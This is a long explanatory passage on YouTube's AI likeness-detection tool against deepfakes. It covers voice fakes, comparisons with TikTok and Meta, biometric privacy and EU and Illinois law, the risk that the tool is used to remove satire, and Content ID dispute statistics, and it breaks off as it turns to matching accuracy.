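Every adult can now use the tool, but celebrities and broadcasters can more easily get help with the matches it finds. CAA, whose clients include Beyoncé, Bob Dylan and Sabrina Carpenter, has staff for this work, and Music Business Worldwide notes that agents and managers can review matches for a client without verifying their own identities. France Télévisions can give the job to an employee. Ana would have to find a friend with the time to do it and make that friend an editor of her channel.

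YouTube often can't know whether the person shown in a deepfake agreed to it. This makes it difficult to remove obvious deepfakes before anyone complains, as critics might prefer. Tubefilter reports that many top creators are developing AI versions of themselves, and an automatic system would remove videos of these versions along with the scams. Some people may also decide that a fake of them is harmless or funny. YouTube has called the number of removal requests "very small", according to Sato (2026), though people could have several reasons for not asking.

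The case for leaving the choice with the person is weaker for some videos than for others. A creator might authorise an AI double to present a cooking lesson, but few would authorise one to sell an unlicensed medicine. YouTube could let enrolled people state in advance that they never endorse medicines or investments, much as copyright owners set policies in Content ID. It could then immediately review any match that appears to show them doing so.

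### A fake Eminem and other borrowed voices

In early September 2026, a song called "I'm Back" spread on YouTube under Eminem's name. Tangermann (2026), in *Someone AI-Generated a Completely Fake Eminem Song and It's Going Viral*, describes it as an AI imitation almost 12 minutes long, with the same title as a real Eminem track from 26 years earlier. It had well over 100,000 views within about a week. It appeared above the real "I'm Back" and several of his hit singles in a YouTube search for "Eminem", and commenters congratulated the rapper on his return.

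The song imitated how Eminem sounds. A face search might find a music video that also showed an AI-generated Eminem, but if the same song played over a still picture of a microphone, the software would have no face to compare. Content ID might not help either, because the song was new rather than a copy of an existing recording.

Labelling failed in this case too. YouTube had not put an AI label on the video, and nothing in the title warned listeners. The uploader had put a disclaimer in the description, calling the song a "fan-made audiovisual project".

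Cloned voices also cause trouble outside music. An anonymous YouTuber used AI to make the voice of the French actor Denis Podalydès read texts aloud. Krug (2026), in *Denis Podalydès*, reports that the actor won a first victory in court in July 2026. In August, according to Journal du Net's *Denis Podalydès porte plainte contre le créateur d'une chaîne YouTube* (2026), he was taking legal action against the channel's creator. The tool can't find a fake like this. A well-known actor can go to court over it, but most people would have to rely on the complaint form.

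Voice fakes were a known problem long before YouTube opened the tool to the public. In 2023, after a song imitating the rapper Drake drew hundreds of thousands of streams, the company said it was developing a system to help its music partners remove imitations of an artist's "singing or rapping voice". By March 2026 Sony Music had asked streaming platforms to take down more than 135,000 songs that it said fraudsters had made with AI to impersonate its artists. YouTube's tool searched only for faces, so it was no use against most of these imitations.

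The singing-voice tool that YouTube announced in December addresses this kind of fake. Flynn (2026) reports in *YouTube cracks down on AI-generated music* that artists can't yet earn money from the imitations the tool finds.

It is uncertain whether the tool would have caught the fake Eminem. YouTube now refers to singing voices and no longer mentions rapping, but Daddy Yankee, who raps and sings, endorses the tool in Diab's announcement, which suggests that it covers both. Eminem would also have to take part. And if the new tool searches only new uploads, as the face search does, it will not find a song posted in September.

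Nothing in the same announcement helps Podalydès, whose speaking voice was stolen. YouTube's planned matching of speaking voices may not help him either, if the company uses it only to confirm a face.

### What TikTok and Meta offer

Someone who makes a convincing fake can post it on several platforms within minutes, so how much YouTube's tool protects people depends partly on what other platforms do. TikTok's tool is the most similar to YouTube's. According to *After YouTube, TikTok is testing its own AI likeness detection tool* (Priyadarshini, July 17, 2026), TikTok was testing it with some creators in the United States. Creators verify their identity through Jumio, an outside company, using an ID and a live selfie. TikTok then scans new posts and shows creators possible matches, which they can report (Net Influencer, *TikTok Tests AI Likeness Detection Tool, Following YouTube's Playbook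 on Deepfakes*).

TikTok began the global launch on November 20 with a small group of users. CP24 describes a gradual rollout to politicians and accounts with many followers, but doesn't give a minimum follower count. Kitson (2026), in *TikTok introduces new AI detection tool to combat deepfakes*, mentions only politicians and government officials. Participants receive notifications about suspicious videos and accounts, and their reports go directly to TikTok's safety staff. Flagging accounts is useful because a scammer may run a whole profile in a politician's name, and removing one video leaves the profile in place.

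Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, used face recognition against fakes before YouTube did. In October 2024 it announced tests aimed at scam advertisements that use celebrities' faces. When Meta's systems already suspect an advertisement is a scam, software compares the face in it with the public figure's profile pictures. If the faces match and Meta concludes that the advertisement is a scam, it blocks the advertisement. Meta chose the public figures itself and told them they could opt out, although in the European Union and Britain it later asked them to opt in. Кратюк, in *TikTok проти дейпфейків*, contrasts this with TikTok, which checks faces only with the creator's consent.

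| | YouTube | TikTok | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can take part | Adults who own or manage a channel, and celebrities through their agencies | Politicians and accounts with many followers | Public figures whom Meta selects |
| How they join | Government ID and selfie video | ID and live selfie through an outside company | Meta enrols them, or invites them in the EU and Britain |
| What the software searches | New uploads | New posts | Advertisements that Meta already suspects |
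| Who has to act on a match | The person, then YouTube | The person, then TikTok | Meta |

Meta's system requires the least work from the person depicted. It can act without a complaint because it deals only with suspected scam advertisements, and hardly anyone would consent to appear in one. This narrow aim is also its main limitation, because the system would not examine a fake interview that nobody pays to promote. YouTube's tool covers a much wider range of videos, but the person depicted has to sort through them.

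A newsreader in Delahousse's position would have to deal with YouTube, TikTok and Meta separately. On YouTube she would enrol, check her list and file a privacy complaint about each fake. If her TikTok account had enough followers to qualify, she would prove her identity again there, and she would report the copies under TikTok's rules. In France she would also accept Meta's invitation, which would help if a scammer used her face to advertise an investment, but she would have to find and report the fake interview by hand on Facebook and Instagram. The other companies would not have to remove the interview because YouTube had.

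Ana has fewer options. She can enrol on YouTube, but she is not a politician or public figure, and her following is small. If the diet-pill video appears on TikTok or Instagram, she will probably learn of it only when a viewer tells her.

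## The objection that it collects too much biometric data

Users of the tool must give YouTube images of their face, their legal name and a picture of their ID. Some critics who agree that deepfakes are a serious problem think this is too much to require. They worry about what Google, which owns YouTube, might later do with the biometric data. If the data is stolen, people can't change their face the way they would change a password. The tool also scans the faces of people who appear in uploaded videos but never signed up for it.

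### What YouTube keeps about an enrolled person

On its Help page, YouTube describes four kinds of data that it holds on an enrolled person.

| Data | What YouTube uses it for | How long it stays |
|---|---|---|
| Selfie video | Verifying identity, building the template, showing reviewers a still | Up to three years after the last sign-in to YouTube |
| Full legal name | Filling in removal requests, labelling matches on shared channels | Up to three years after the last sign-in |
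| Likeness template | Comparing the face with new uploads | Up to three years after the last sign-in |
| Information from the ID | Verifying identity | In the person's Google payments profile, where they can delete it |

The three-year limit runs from the last sign-in, so it doesn't protect people who keep using YouTube. If Ana signs in every week until 2036, YouTube can hold her template until 2039. The limit mainly protects people who stop signing in and forget that they enrolled.

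Ana can end the storage sooner by turning the tool off or deleting her account. If she turns it off, YouTube promises to delete the selfie video, the name and the template, but gives no deadline. The information from her ID is stored in a different part of her Google account, and she apparently has to delete it there herself.

YouTube clearly needs the template, but its reasons for keeping the selfie video once the template exists are less obvious. A still from the video helps reviewers recognise Ana. There is probably also a technical reason. Vectors from two different neural networks are not comparable, so if YouTube replaced its network, it would need pictures of her to build a new template.

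Few people besides YouTube's reviewers and colleagues on a shared channel should see any of this information. The reviewers may get the still, and the colleagues get the legal name, which a performer who uses a stage name might not want a newly hired editor to know.

Creators who earn money on YouTube have usually already given Google their name and payment details. When YouTube opened the tool to all adults, it began asking for ID from people who had never had to prove their identity to post a video. Malwarebytes' *YouTube wants your face to fight deepfakes* (2026) quotes a creator who was "100% on board, up until the ID upload".

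### The dispute of December 2025

Before the wider opening, critics objected to the sign-up form, which tied the tool to Google's general privacy policy. According to CNBC's *YouTube’s new AI deepfake tracking tool is alarming experts and creators* (2025), Google says in that policy that it can use public content, including biometric information, "to help train Google's AI models and build products and features". The critics concluded that the policy allowed Google to train AI on the faces of people who enrolled.

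YouTube told CNBC that Google had never used creators' biometric data to train AI models. YouTube spokesperson Jack Malon said the data was "only used for identity verification purposes and to power this specific safety feature". The company was considering clearer wording for the sign-up form but would not change the underlying policy.

Dan Neely, chief executive of Vermillio, was not satisfied, arguing that training data is becoming "strategic gold" as Google competes in AI and that creators who hand control of their face to a platform may never get it back. Vermillio made the argument at more length in *YouTube Exploiting Your Likeness is not a "False Alarm"*, whose title responds to a phrase YouTube had used on X about the criticism. A statement that Google has not trained on the data covers only the past, while creators who enrol have to rely on what Google will do for years afterwards.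 Google may change its mind if the data becomes valuable enough, and a policy that permits the use would let it go ahead without asking. Vermillio wanted Google to change the policy's language and permanently wall off the data. It also saw a conflict of interest in letting a platform that profits from distributing videos be solely responsible for protecting the faces in them.

Luke Arrigoni, chief executive of Loti, called the risks "enormous" because the release that creators accept allows someone to attach a name to the biometrics of a face, and so to create a synthetic likeness of that person. Faces with verified names could teach a video generator to produce a particular person on request, whereas anonymous faces can teach it what people look like in general. Neither Neely nor Arrigoni would recommend that clients enrol.

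Loti and Vermillio both sell likeness protection, which YouTube offers for free. Loti raised $16.2 million in April 2025 after opening its product to the general public, according to Biometric Update's *Google allows biometrics for YouTube likeness detection to be used in AI training* (2025). Vermillio says its complaint "isn't about selling services", but the same web page promotes its product, TraceID. Clients of either company presumably still have to supply pictures of their face and trust the company with them. But neither company both runs a video platform and builds a leading video generator, as Google does.

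The critics could be right about the policy despite their commercial interest, but its wording supports them less than the headlines suggest. CNBC quotes only the part about training models and building products, and paraphrases the part about biometric information. Biometric Update puts both parts in quotation marks, as if Google had written the whole sentence. The sentence is also about public content, and a selfie video that Ana sends to YouTube for verification is not public in any ordinary sense.

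Her cooking videos are already public, though, and staying out of likeness detection does not protect them. CNBC reported in July 2025 that Google trained its video generator Veo 3 on some of the more than 20 billion videos uploaded to YouTube. A creator who refuses to enrol may already have given Google hundreds of hours of training footage, in which case enrolment adds little to what Google could learn about their face. But it does add a verified link to their legal name, which is what worried Arrigoni.

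### What YouTube promises now

The Help page now covers training explicitly. Ana can enrol without ticking the separate checkbox that lets YouTube use her face and voice templates to develop and improve "likeness detection models". If she gives that permission, she can withdraw it at any time. Unless she expressly agrees, YouTube says it will use the data only to verify her identity and run the tool for her. The permission is narrower than the one described by Mysterium VPN, a seller of privacy software, which says the checkbox allows Google to train its "AI models".

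It is unclear when YouTube added this option. Tecnobits' *YouTube Likeness Detection* (2025), a guide published the month before the dispute, gives the same storage period and says the biometric data is only for detection. It doesn't mention a second consent, but a guide could easily omit one. The option was on YouTube's Help page by April 2026, so YouTube did not introduce it for the public opening in May. Rijo describes the same arrangement in November.

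In its March announcement, YouTube said that data from the setup "is not used to train Google's generative AI models". On its Help page, YouTube makes the same promise but adds "without your consent". The added words leave YouTube free to ask for that consent later, which is less worrying than a right to use the data without asking.

These promises address the objection for present use. YouTube says plainly that the face of anyone who leaves the box empty will not be used to train a video generator. The promises do not resolve Neely's concern about future use, because YouTube can rewrite a Help page at any time, and it had told CNBC that it would not change the general policy. After the May opening, Biometric Update's *YouTube broadens biometric likeness protection against AI deepfakes* reported that the tool still faced questions about that policy. YouTube could settle the matter by putting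 the restriction into the terms people accept when they enrol and promising to delete their data before any change takes effect.

Ana can withdraw the optional consent by unticking the box, but YouTube doesn't say what happens to models it has already improved with her templates, and engineers cannot easily remove one person's influence from a trained network. Detection and generation are also less separate than the wording implies, because developers of face-swapping software often use a face-recognition network during training to score how closely the result resembles the target. There is no evidence that Google uses likeness detection this way, but a better detector would be suitable for it.

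Creators could also confuse the tool with YouTube's AI avatars. People who make an avatar record their face and voice, and YouTube uses those recordings to generate content. Separate terms cover the avatars, so a promise about recordings made for one feature does not automatically apply to recordings made for the other.

### Scanning people who never enrolled

The tool checks the face of a child in the background of somebody's birthday video, even though the child, unlike Ana, cannot read the terms and decide whether to accept them.

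YouTube denies that this amounts to facial recognition of everyone, saying it discards the scans and cannot identify anyone who has not enrolled. PPC Land's *YouTube expands likeness detection to politicians and journalists* agrees that the tool is not general facial recognition. Most criticism has been about enrolled people's data, although Mysterium VPN drew attention to the scanning of everyone else.

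The claim that YouTube cannot identify bystanders is true in a limited sense. The passer-by's face in the holiday film, for example, scored 0.44 against Ana's template. If the tool works like most face matching, it had to turn the passer-by's face into a vector before it could rule out a match with Ana. It could not name the passer-by because it had no template for her. If she enrols next week, the same software will recognise her in the next holiday film. Her vector is the same kind of data as Ana's, so her protection comes from the missing template and the vector's quick deletion.

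Lookalikes are a harder case, because YouTube's promise to discard data immediately covers only faces that don't match. The stranger who scored 0.72 matches at a threshold of 0.65, so her video appears on Ana's list. YouTube also says it does not store data on people who appear in scanned videos, but it does not explain how that works for someone it has mistaken for Ana.

### European law

In Europe, YouTube relies on consent for enrolled people's data and on "legitimate interests" for the rest. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation allows a company to use personal data without consent if it has a legitimate interest that the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh. Protecting people from deepfakes is plausibly such an interest. But Article 9 sets stricter conditions for certain biometric data, and a legitimate interest alone does not meet them.

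Whether the scans are biometric data depends first on Article 4, which requires that the data result from "specific technical processing" of a person's physical or behavioural characteristics and "allow or confirm the unique identification" of that person. An ordinary video of the passer-by does not qualify just because it shows her face, but a vector made from her face probably does, since its purpose is to distinguish faces. YouTube could reply that the vector cannot identify her unless there is something to compare it with.

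Article 9 then applies if the company processes the data "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person". YouTube's best argument is that it is trying to identify Ana, not the passer-by. The opposing argument is that searching a crowd for one person means checking the identity of everyone in it, including the passer-by, whose check came out negative.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, discussed a very similar case in its 2020 guidelines on video devices. In that case, a hotel uses face recognition to alert the manager when a VIP arrives. The VIPs have agreed to this, but the system has to scan the other guests to find them. The board considers this illegal unless all those guests have consented too.

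If regulators treated YouTube like the hotel, it would need one of the exceptions in Article 9. One is explicit consent, which YouTube cannot get from every person in every upload. Another covers data that people have manifestly made public themselves, but the passer-by did not post the holiday film. A third covers substantial public interest, but it requires a basis in EU or national law, and YouTube mentions none on its Help page.

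YouTube could point out that a hotel guest is physically under surveillance, whereas the people in a video have already appeared on a platform that checks uploads for many reasons. The board's guidelines also do not bind courts. Still, the hotel example suggests that YouTube's reliance on legitimate interests could be seriously challenged even if it deletes every scan within a second, because quick deletion reduces the harm but the people scanned still haven't consented.

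### Illinois law

Illinois has one of the strictest biometric laws in the United States, the Biometric Information Privacy Act, which lets people sue companies themselves. In *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, the federal appeals judge Nelson (2024) sets out its main rules. Before a company collects a biometric identifier, such as a fingerprint, a voiceprint or a "scan of hand or face geometry", it must tell the person in writing why it is collecting the identifier and how long it will keep it, and get written permission. It must delete the data once the original purpose is fulfilled or within three years of the person's last interaction with it, whichever comes first.

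YouTube's terms for enrolled people closely follow these rules. The company states the purpose, asks for agreement and keeps the data for up to three years after the last sign-in. The three-year limit probably comes from the Illinois deadline.

For everyone else, the *Zellmer* case is the closest precedent. Clayton Zellmer had never used Facebook, but friends uploaded photographs of him. Facebook's Tag Suggestions feature turned each face in a photograph into a vector, which the company called a face signature, and compared it with the stored templates of certain users. It then deleted the signature whether or not there was a match. YouTube appears to use much the same procedure on bystanders.

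A lower court had ruled for Facebook because the company could not possibly get consent from every stranger in a photograph. The appeals court rejected that reasoning and held that the law protects people who have no relationship with a company, however inconvenient that is. Zellmer still lost, because the court found that a face signature could not identify him and was therefore not a biometric identifier.

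That result favours YouTube, but it depends on the evidence in that case. A Facebook product manager had declared that nobody could work backwards from a signature to a person, and the judges thought Zellmer had not rebutted this. Another plaintiff might argue that working backwards is unnecessary, because comparing a signature with the right template is enough to identify someone. Facebook also compared each signature only with those of the uploader's connections who had enabled face recognition, while YouTube says it searches for every enrolled person.

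The court also left open whether creating a signature for a fraction of a second counts as collecting it, because it had already decided that signatures were not biometric identifiers. YouTube's defence could depend on the answer. The law firm Sandberg Phoenix notes that the decision does not bind Illinois courts, which could disagree with it on either point.

### Lawsuits over similar products

News coverage up to early December 2026 mentions no lawsuit, regulator's decision or formal complaint about likeness detection. This is weak evidence that the tool is lawful, because it has been open to the public for only half a year and bystanders cannot tell when it scans them.

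People have sued Google over similar features. In 2022 an Illinois resident, Brad Marschke, brought a proposed class action over YouTube's tool for blurring faces in uploaded videos. Biometric Update's *Blurring a face on YouTube can violate BIPA* reports his argument that YouTube stores images of people's faces, if only briefly, while it blurs them. Likeness detection could lead to a similar suit even if, like the blurring tool, it is meant to protect privacy.

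The more recent cases are about Google's Nest home cameras, which can recognise familiar visitors. To do that, a camera must also examine strangers. *Google Nest Facial Recognition Lawsuits Over Familiar Faces* (Levine, 2026) describes three class actions, since combined into one, which allege that the feature scans and stores the faces of passers-by, neighbours and children without their consent. Law360's *Google Sued Again Over Nest 'Harvesting' Passersby Data* puts the number of people allegedly affected in the millions. The allegations are unproven, and they have limited relevance to YouTube because they concern stored faces, while YouTube says it keeps none from bystanders. A ruling that scanning alone requires consent would affect YouTube much more.

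### The choice for an ordinary user

For some people, the tool is clearly worth the biometric data it collects. Mikhail Varshavski, the physician known as Doctor Mike, told CNBC that he uses it to review dozens of AI-manipulated videos a week. He worries that fakes could give his viewers dangerous medical advice. His face already appears in hundreds of hours of public video, so one more short recording reveals almost nothing new.

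A schoolteacher who opens a channel just to enrol gives up more privacy than Doctor Mike does and probably gets less protection. She may never have posted a video, so her selfie could be the best recording of her face that YouTube has, and it is stored with her legal name. In return, YouTube searches for fakes of her that may not exist.

The tool doesn't search older videos, so people have to enrol before a fake appears. Its value also depends on what YouTube does after finding one, and another creator quoted by Malwarebytes would be more in favour of the tool if YouTube actually acted on reports of fakes. According to the same article, privacy advocates worry more broadly that the tool could make it normal to hand biometric data to large platforms. That might happen if millions of people enrol, though one teacher's decision would have little effect.

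As far as YouTube's description shows, the tool works the same for an enrolled person who leaves the optional box empty. People can also limit how long they take part. A candidate for a town council could enrol before the campaign and turn the tool off after the election. YouTube's own terms would then require it to delete the selfie video, name and template, and the candidate could remove the ID information from the payments profile the same day.

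## The objection that it can block lawful videos

Satirists imitate politicians, officials and celebrities more than anyone else, and these public figures can now get a list of new videos that may contain an AI version of their face. They can sort the list by views and complain about any video on it, using a form that YouTube has partly filled in. YouTube then decides whether the video counts as satire. A candidate may use the tool against people who make fun of her before turning it off after the election.

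Before the tool existed, a sketch with 300 views was fairly safe because its target was unlikely to see it. Now the target may see it before the public does. A campaign can pay someone to go through the list of videos the tool finds, while a comedian often works alone. The campaign risks only a few minutes of work by filing a complaint, but the comedian can lose the video if YouTube accepts it. YouTube also has more reason to worry about an angry senator than an unknown comedian. Some comedians will respond by leaving politicians out of their videos, and there is no way to count the sketches they decide not to make.

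People can object to lawful videos in good faith, because those who are mocked often believe that the mockery is something worse. Cato Institute (2026), a commentary from the libertarian think tank, describes how Senator Peter Welch argued that the NO FAKES Act was needed to stop an AI advertisement attacking Becca Balint, a member of Congress from Vermont, because the advertisement "was not satire". That may be true, but an attack on a politician doesn't have to be satire to be lawful.

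The public also can't tell which politicians receive these lists. When YouTube began its pilot for officials and candidates in March, it refused to name the participants, and Axios got no answer when it asked about President Trump. Since May, an adult politician with a channel has been able to enrol like anyone else.

### What civil-liberties groups have criticised

No major civil-liberties group seems to have published a position on likeness detection itself. These groups have criticized the NO FAKES Act and automated filters, but only part of that criticism applies to YouTube's tool.

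In June 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, joined the American Civil Liberties Union, the Center for Democracy & Technology and several other groups in signing a letter that asked senators not to advance the bill. The groups warned of a "heckler's veto", in which someone who dislikes a lawful video could get it taken down just by complaining. A platform that wrongly left a video up as satire could face a penalty of up to $750,000 per work, so removing anything doubtful would be safer. Because the bill is not yet law, YouTube can leave doubtful satire online without risking that penalty. But YouTube supports the bill, and if Congress passed it in this form, the company would have to judge the same complaints with the penalty in mind.

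EFF's *Tell Congress* (2026) objects that the bill would push platforms to search for "anything that might be a digital replica", whereas current filters look for copies of particular works. YouTube has already built a tool that does something close to this, without a law requiring it.

Techdirt's *The NO FAKES Act Has Changed*, an article by EFF, also criticises the copyright filters that platforms use today because they confuse two musicians playing the same public-domain piece, react to a few seconds of matching material, and often miss the context that makes a use lawful. A face search also misses context, since a fraud and a parody can produce the same score. EFF thinks a copyright filter should at most flag apparent copies of whole works for a person to review. Likeness detection leaves the decision to people, but the person being parodied is the first to review the video.

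### A satirical video, from upload to dispute

Suppose Ruth Calder is running for governor and has voted three times against funding bridge repairs. On the Thursday before the election, a comedian named Leo posts a 40-second AI video. In it, a realistic likeness of Calder stands in front of a collapsed bridge, calls it "a great saving" and recommends a brand of snorkel to commuters.

Leo has to label the video because YouTube's *Disclosing use of altered or synthetic content* covers realistic content that makes a real person appear to say something they didn't. He selects the "altered content" setting, and YouTube adds a label.

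Calder enrolled in the summer, so the tool checks the upload for her face and puts the video on her list. The only published condition at this stage is that a new video may contain an enrolled person's face. The video is listed whether or not it is satire, and no reviewer has looked at it.

On Friday, a campaign employee with editor access to Calder's channel opens the list. On its Help page, YouTube tells people to request removal if they think a video violates its privacy policy. It tells anyone who chooses the copyright option instead to first consider exceptions such as fair use, but its instructions for likeness requests don't include a similar reminder about parody. The employee thinks the video is unfair and files a likeness request.

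A reviewer at YouTube now applies the six criteria for removal. Four are easy to judge. The video is synthetic, it is realistic and Calder is identifiable, which all favour removal, while Leo's label favours keeping it. The other two conflict. The video criticises a candidate's voting record just before an election, so it has an obvious claim to be satire in the public interest. But YouTube also considers whether a public figure appears to endorse a product, and the fake Calder endorses a snorkel. The reviewer has to decide whether a joke endorsement counts, whether viewers will understand the joke, and how much the label offsets the realism.

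In March, YouTube vice president Leslie Miller told reporters that YouTube would probably leave a video of a world leader online if it was "clear parody", according to techyes' *Youtube is expanding its ai deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists*. But the exception for parody is needed mainly for realistic videos, where parody is hardest to recognise. A cartoon of Calder in a snorkel would be clear parody, but it probably wouldn't be realistic enough to qualify for removal anyway.

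YouTube may give Leo time to edit the video before it decides. Tubefilter (2024) reported that uploaders had 48 hours, but the current privacy guidelines don't give a number. If the limit is still 48 hours and YouTube writes to him on Friday evening, he has until Sunday evening. He could cut the snorkel, but that would remove the best joke along with the endorsement.

If he changes nothing and YouTube upholds the complaint on Sunday night, the resulting likeness claim can restrict the video or block it completely. YouTube has not explained what determines which happens.

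Leo disputes it as parody, so he has to show that his use of her face is "transformative". In US copyright law, a use is transformative if it gives the original a new meaning or purpose, but it is less clear how that applies to a face. Leo made Calder look as lifelike as he could and changed only her message, so a reviewer could reasonably decide either way. YouTube already considered parody when it judged the complaint, and it doesn't say whether a different person reviews the dispute. If the answer takes two days, it arrives on Tuesday night, after the polls have closed.

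### Why a label does not defeat a claim

Viewers can see from Leo's label that the video is synthetic, but according to Google's documentation, quoted by Rijo, the label does "not allow you to use someone's likeness without permission".

There are good reasons for this rule. If a label were enough, the scammer who made Ana's diet-pill video could keep it online by ticking a box. Viewers can overlook a label, and someone can repost the video elsewhere without it. Some fakes, such as sexual ones, are harmful even when everyone knows they are fake.

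European authorities also treat labelling and permission as separate matters. The EU's AI Act has required labels on deepfakes since August 2, 2026, but a correctly labelled deepfake can still violate someone's rights. PPC Land cites a decision by Italy's data protection authority that synthetic depictions of the journalist Enrico Mentana still caused harm even though they were disclosed as synthetic.

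The rule is harder to defend when it applies to political satire. The best reason to remove a fake speech by a candidate is that voters might believe it, and a prominent label makes that less likely. The candidate's lack of consent should matter little, because hardly anyone consents to being mocked. YouTube could give a label much more weight when a video comments on a politician's public conduct.

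### Real recordings and news reports

The tool can also help a politician complain about a genuine video. Suppose a voter films Calder insulting nurses at a public meeting and uploads the video. Because the tool sometimes shows people genuine footage, the clip may appear on Calder's list, with the option to request its removal as a fake.

The voter can answer that the recording is authentic and unedited. The original file from the phone would help prove this, but somebody who had only reposted the clip might not have it. A campaign that knowingly lies risks losing its account, since YouTube penalises false complaints. That risk would not deter a candidate who has forgotten the remark and thinks the clip must be AI-generated.

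Journalists face a similar problem, because a report that exposes a deepfake usually has to show part of it. If a French broadcaster used ten seconds of the fake Delahousse interview to warn its viewers, the tool could match the realistic synthetic face in the report to an enrolled person. News is one of the grounds for a dispute, so the broadcaster should win, but by then the fake may have spread for days without the correction. YouTube also may not reliably distinguish deepfakes from legitimate journalism. In January 2026, PPC Land documented deepfake scams that stayed on YouTube while legitimate journalism lost its advertising income.

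### What Content ID's record shows

YouTube has much more experience with copyright disputes. Three of its reports on Content ID show how often uploaders object and how often they win. Tubefilter (2021) gives the figures from the first report, YouTube gives those for late 2023, and TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* gives the latest.

| Period | Claims | Disputed | Share disputed | Disputes won by uploaders |
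|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2021 | 723 million | 3.7 million | 0.51% | 2.2 million (60%) |
| Second half of 2023 | 1.02 billion | 4.2 million | 0.41% | 2.8 million (66%) |
| All of 2025 | 2.50 billion | 12.8 million | 0.51% | about 8.7 million (67%) |

YouTube counts a dispute as resolved in the uploader's favor if the claimant releases the claim or doesn't reply within 30 days, so some of the 8.7 million claims may have been valid. Some of the 99.5 percent of claims that nobody disputed were wrong. An uploader may leave a wrong claim undisputed because they don't know their use is lawful or don't think a dispute is worth the trouble.

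Few uploaders appeal after losing a dispute, although most appeals succeed. About 1.4 million disputes failed in the 2023 half-year, and uploaders appealed only 6 percent of them. Appeals succeeded 54 percent of the time, counting those from people who had skipped the dispute stage. In 2025 the success rate was 75 percent.

Critics of likeness detection see these figures as a warning that a system can make millions of mistakes while almost nobody complains. But Content ID and likeness detection differ in ways that make it hard to predict one system's mistakes from the other's.

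Most importantly, Content ID generates most of its claims automatically. A news channel once gave YouTube public-domain footage of a NASA Mars rover as a reference file, and Content ID then made claims against everyone else who had used the footage, including NASA. A bad face match can't trigger claims automatically, because someone on Calder's staff has to look at each video and decide whether to complain.

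A typical Content ID claim also does less damage to a video than a likeness claim. Copyright owners chose to earn money from over 90 percent of the claims made in 2025, so the uploader usually lost income but kept the audience. A person making a likeness claim can't choose to earn money from the video instead.

The two systems also differ in who decides. According to YouTube's *Dispute a Content ID claim*, the claimant reviews both the dispute and the appeal because YouTube can't determine what qualifies as fair use. For likeness complaints, YouTube judges parody itself. That is better for Leo than having Calder judge his joke. But a Content ID claim would expire 30 days after he disputed it if her campaign had stopped answering its email after the election. YouTube has announced no similar deadline for likeness complaints.

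In a copyright dispute, if the uploader keeps objecting, YouTube puts the video back unless the claimant sues. According to TorrentFreak, 10,698 claims reached this stage in 2025, and fewer than 1 percent led to a lawsuit. YouTube has published no process that would let Leo make Calder either sue him or let the video return. Leo also can't rely on the First Amendment against YouTube, because it restricts the government, not private companies.

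### A closer precedent

YouTube's public copyright form resembles likeness detection more closely than Content ID does. Anyone can use the form, a person has to file each request, and YouTube reviews it. YouTube limits access to Content ID, partly to prevent abuse, and had approved only 7,626 copyright owners to use it in 2025.

The form attracts a lot of abuse. In 2025 YouTube's reviewers judged that more than 6 percent of the requests were probably false claims of ownership, over ten times the rate for its other copyright tools. Uploaders contested 9.9 percent of removals made through the form, compared with 0.51 percent of Content ID claims. In its report on late 2023, YouTube mentions political actors who tried to censor political speech and companies that tried to suppress criticism of their products.

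During those six months, YouTube removed 86.3 percent of the videos reported through the form. It refused 0.42 percent of requests because of a copyright exception such as fair use. Most people who use the form presumably report plain copies, so the low figure isn't necessarily alarming. But it does mean that YouTube has relatively little experience of refusing complaints on the ground most similar to parody.

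YouTube can fairly answer that likeness detection has an ID check, which the copyright form lacks. The check should stop the kind of impersonators who file copyright complaints under false names, but it won't stop Calder, who really is the person in the video and wants it removed.

### How far YouTube's other safeguards go

YouTube can answer the free-expression objection by pointing to its March promise that detection would not guarantee removal and that parody would stay protected. Unlike a filter that blocks whatever it finds, this policy should leave Leo's video up if the reviewer understands it. But the promise depends on the reviewer's judgement, and the public can't check how YouTube has decided similar cases.

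YouTube also promises that likeness claims won't lead to strikes, so a politician can't close a channel by filing repeated complaints. Leo could post a new sketch about Calder the next day, as long as it isn't another version of the one YouTube removed. But a joke about Tuesday's election has little value if YouTube doesn't restore it until Wednesday.

Publicity may protect satire better than either promise. Under the changes announced in August, Leo should be able to see who filed the claim, unless YouTube withholds the name for privacy reasons. He could then tell his audience that Calder's campaign had blocked a joke about bridges, and that story might reach more voters than the joke did. A sensible campaign would consider that risk before complaining. Publicity offers less protection to someone with 50 subscribers and no press contacts.

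These safeguards would also matter less if YouTube started to block videos before publication. According to a daily.dev summary of TechCrunch's reporting from March, the company might eventually stop violating uploads from going live. That would help against scams, which do their damage in the first hours. But Leo's audience would never see the video, and YouTube would have to decide whether it was parody before it was published.

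### Doubts about appeals

Many creators don't trust YouTube to review appeals carefully. In November 2025, some reported that their appeals were rejected within minutes, and questioned the company's statements that people review appeals by hand. YouTube responded publicly, according to PPC Land. These complaints were about appeals in general, and a quick rejection can be correct if an appeal clearly has no merit. Leo's dispute would take longer to judge, since a reviewer would have to watch the video and know something about Calder's record.

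Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026) describes a more serious failure, in a copyright case. In October 2026 a company called Media Nov Records claimed to own Samantha Shokin's recording of a 19th-century Bulgarian folk song. YouTube removed her five-year-old video, gave her channel a strike and rejected both of her appeals. When the news site 404 Media contacted Media Nov, the company dropped the claim within minutes. Its explanation was that the video had not received views, though it had 125,000.

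Shokin's case shows that YouTube can reject an appeal that should have been easy to grant, because nobody owns a song that old and the recording was her own. It is much harder to decide whether Leo's video is satire. But Media Nov used software to file its claims, while a likeness complaint requires a person who has verified their identity.

There seems to be no documented case of a politician using likeness detection to block satire, but this is only slightly reassuring because YouTube publishes almost nothing that would reveal one. It has not disclosed how many likeness claims it has upheld, how many came from officials or candidates, or how many requests it refused because a video was parody. It also hasn't said who reviews disputes, how long they take or, most importantly, how they end. A musician who disputes a Content ID claim can look up that uploaders win about two times in three,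 but Leo would have to decide whether to dispute without knowing if anyone in his position has ever won.

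## How well the matching works, and what the small number of removals shows

YouTube has published no accuracy figures for likeness detection. It says on its Help page that the tool can miss fakes and may show people genuine footage of themselves, but it hasn't said how often either happens or how often a match shows the wrong person.

Tests of similar software give a rough idea of how well the tool works. The tool must recognise Ana's face and then tell a deepfake of her from a real recording. Researchers usually test these two tasks separately, and the software does much better at the first.

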